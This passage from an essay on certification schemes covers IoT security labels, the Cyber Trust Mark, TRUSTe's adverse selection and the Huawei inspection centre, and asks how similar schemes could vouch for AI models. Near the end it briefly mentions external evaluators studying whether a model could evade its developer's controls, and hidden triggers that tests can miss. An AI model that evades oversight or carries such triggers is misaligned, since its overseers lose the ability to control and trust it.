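It isn't known whether the labels have made devices safer. The scheme's managers told Cybersecurity Magazine that they count labelled products, track moves to higher levels and survey public awareness. When the scheme was fairly new, OpenGov Asia reported a survey in which half of adults had heard of it. These figures measure how widely makers and shoppers have taken up the label. To measure its effect on safety, the agency would have to compare how often attackers break into labelled and unlabelled devices, or into devices at different levels. In 2025, an international operation found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers, but the ministry's factsheet doesn't give the number with labels.

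An AI mark could also use levels, but it should show more clearly which claims were tested and which were only declared. Two asterisks suggest more assurance than one, even though both levels rely on the maker's word. Buyers would learn more if each claim were marked "declared by the vendor" or "tested by a laboratory." This would matter most for claims about a model's behavior, which is much harder to establish from documents than the lack of a default password.

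### The American mark, still without products

The US Cyber Trust Mark is also meant for connected devices, but no product carries it yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules in March 2024. The FCC then chose UL Solutions, an American safety-testing company, to lead the program. In June 2025 the FCC paused the program because UL was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had test sites in China, as Neenan (2026) reported. UL stepped down in December.

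The dispute was about the certifier's provenance, not how well UL tests products. The FCC had a reason to care, since a foreign government could target a body that collects technical details of American devices. The program had to find a new leader, and in April 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named a US nonprofit to take over.

In late October 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how to run the program. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that the commissioner in charge hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that officials still have to decide which security controls a product needs and how laboratories will test them. The mark is only for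 consumer devices that connect by radio and have a sensor or moving part, so an AI model sold to a city couldn't qualify.

The FCC's discussion of renewals is most relevant to AI. An industry committee recommended making manufacturers renew certificates every five years. FCC staff prefer three because they worry that a longer gap would leave shoppers with outdated protection, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). They are also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home cameras, which could do more harm if hacked. The notice also covers checks on products after they go on sale, according to Geller's *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026).

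Even a three-year certificate would last far too long for an AI model. Cognition, for example, changed its base model within months. A certificate for behavior would have to name a model version and expire when the vendor changed it. A certificate for the vendor's security practices could last longer, since those practices don't change with every model.

### When the wrong companies want the seal

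A lax certificate can be worse than none. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known seal for websites that promised to respect privacy. Companies paid up to $7,999 a year for it and largely assessed their own practices.

Edelman judged whether sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems visited websites, signed up with a new email address at each and installed whatever programs the site offered. The systems recorded how much junk mail arrived and whether the programs contained spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with the TRUSTe seal failed these tests (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

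Most certified sites were therefore fine, but a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. In general, a seal is good news only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he controlled for site popularity. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

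A company that customers have reason to doubt may gain much more from a seal than one with a good reputation, so it may be more likely to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 100 vendors each sell an AI summary tool, and 20 of the tools are bad. If a quarter of the 80 vendors with good tools apply for a seal, and three-quarters of the 20 with bad tools do, the certifier gets 20 good tools and 15 bad ones. If it accepts them all, 43 percent of certified tools are bad, compared with 20 percent of all tools.

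A stricter check can reverse this. If the certifier rejects 10 of the 15 bad applicants and no good ones, 20 percent of certified tools are bad, the same as in the whole market, so a buyer learns nothing from the seal. If it rejects 14, the share falls to about 5 percent and the seal is useful. The more a seal attracts bad vendors, the stricter the check has to be for certified tools to be even as good as the market as a whole.

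TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both points may be true, but in the example above, turning away 12 percent of the 35 applicants would remove only about four. Edelman's results describe the sites after certification, so they should already reflect any improvements TRUSTe required.

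TRUSTe could more fairly have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal never covered. TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict how much email a site sent or what its downloads contained. The privacy policy of Maxmoolah, a certified site, allowed it to share addresses, and a single test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Edelman's study is therefore weak evidence that sites broke TRUSTe's rules, but good evidence about what visitors would get if they took the seal as a general sign of honesty. A buyer makes the same mistake by treating a SOC 2 badge as evidence that a model gives accurate answers.

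A competing seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites (1 percent) failing. The fee was similar, but applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. This result does not prove that the seal was informative, since a random group of 287 sites would do as well about 7 percent of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate linked the seal to less trustworthy sites, but that result was not statistically significant either. Overall, the stricter seal showed no clear sign of adverse selection.

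Strictness also limited BBBOnLine's reach. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed the privacy program to new applicants. TRUSTe grew faster, but the quality of the sites it certified seems to have declined as it grew. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed in the meantime, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

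Certifiers have little immediate reason to be strict when the companies they certify pay them. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's study, and decided that none required a member to change anything. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for careless approvals or having them publish complaints. Either could help AI buyers, and insurance linked to a certificate would have some of the same effect as liability.

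SOC 2 and ISO certificates may suffer less from adverse selection than TRUSTe did. Many large customers demand them, so good vendors need them too, and an accountant who signs a false report can lose the right to practice. A compulsory label largely avoids the problem, because every company has to apply. But if every router in the shop has Level 1, the label only guarantees a minimum and can't help anyone choose between them, though that minimum may be all a government wants.

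### The center that inspected Huawei

The British government once used a much more thorough check than a seal. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearance examined the source code of its telecom equipment. Huawei employed the engineers and paid for the center. From 2014, a board led by senior British cybersecurity officials oversaw its work and reported to the government each year.

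The board's 2019 report described serious and widespread engineering faults. One product's software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so engineers fixing a flaw in it might easily miss a copy. The center also struggled to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei couldn't reliably rebuild the same finished software from the source. The board said it could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks were manageable.

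According to the same report, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The inspectors had found bad engineering but no sabotage, and buyers rarely get such a clear distinction between the two.

From the inspections, ministers could judge the code's quality fairly well. They had reasonable grounds to demand repairs from Huawei, and the findings weakened claims that the flaws proved a Chinese plot. But anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it, including a Chinese intelligence agency that had no part in creating it. The inspections also couldn't settle what the Chinese government might later order Huawei to do, or how much of its phone network Britain should entrust to a single supplier.

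Ministers had to decide those questions on other grounds. In January 2020, they allowed Huawei a limited role, keeping it out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capping its share of the rest at 35 percent. The official advice behind that decision listed Huawei's poor engineering and its exposure to Chinese law as separate reasons for caution. In July, the government banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered existing equipment removed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a new American sanction that cut Huawei off from many chips. British officials no longer thought they could vouch for equipment built with the replacements.

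A similar center for AI models could make the same distinction. A public body would be more persuasive than CrowdStrike or Booz Allen, which both sell security services. But the work would be harder than in Banbury, because nobody can read weights the way they can read source code, and tests can miss rare triggers.

A buyer who downloads an open-weight model can easily check that it is the version inspectors tested by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested file. If the fingerprints match, the weights are identical. Customers of an online service can't do this, and have to trust that the supplier is running the version that passed.

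### Inspectors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two American developers gave outsiders access that ordinary testers don't have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

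OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements address a weakness of vendor disclosure by letting someone other than the company see the evidence and report on it. A buyer could use the reports to judge how far to trust a developer's statements. If METR found that Anthropic had left bad results out of its published tests, for example, a city would have reason to doubt the company's other figures.

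The social services department would learn less from a favorable report. An assessor who studies whether a model could evade its developer's controls won't necessarily measure how often the model leaves a diagnosis out of a summary, and can't check how the city has set up its agent. For reports by OpenAI's assessors, a buyer also has to check the agreed scope, since a report can't reveal problems in areas the assessor didn't examine. A delayed report may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

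The White House has arranged broader but probably shallower scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

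Until those standards exist, "externally audited" could mean very different things at different companies. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has some of the same incentives as TRUSTe. Strict standards and published findings would reduce that problem. If the findings stay private, a buyer will learn only that an audit took place.

Even a strict audit of internal controls would resemble ISO/IEC 42001 more than a test of a model. It could show that a company investigates incidents and that its safety staff can stop a release, which matters to a city that will depend on the supplier for years. It wouldn't measure any product's error rate. The accord also doesn't cover Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, or the smaller American companies that build on their models, so it wouldn't help a city considering Devin or a locally hosted Qwen.
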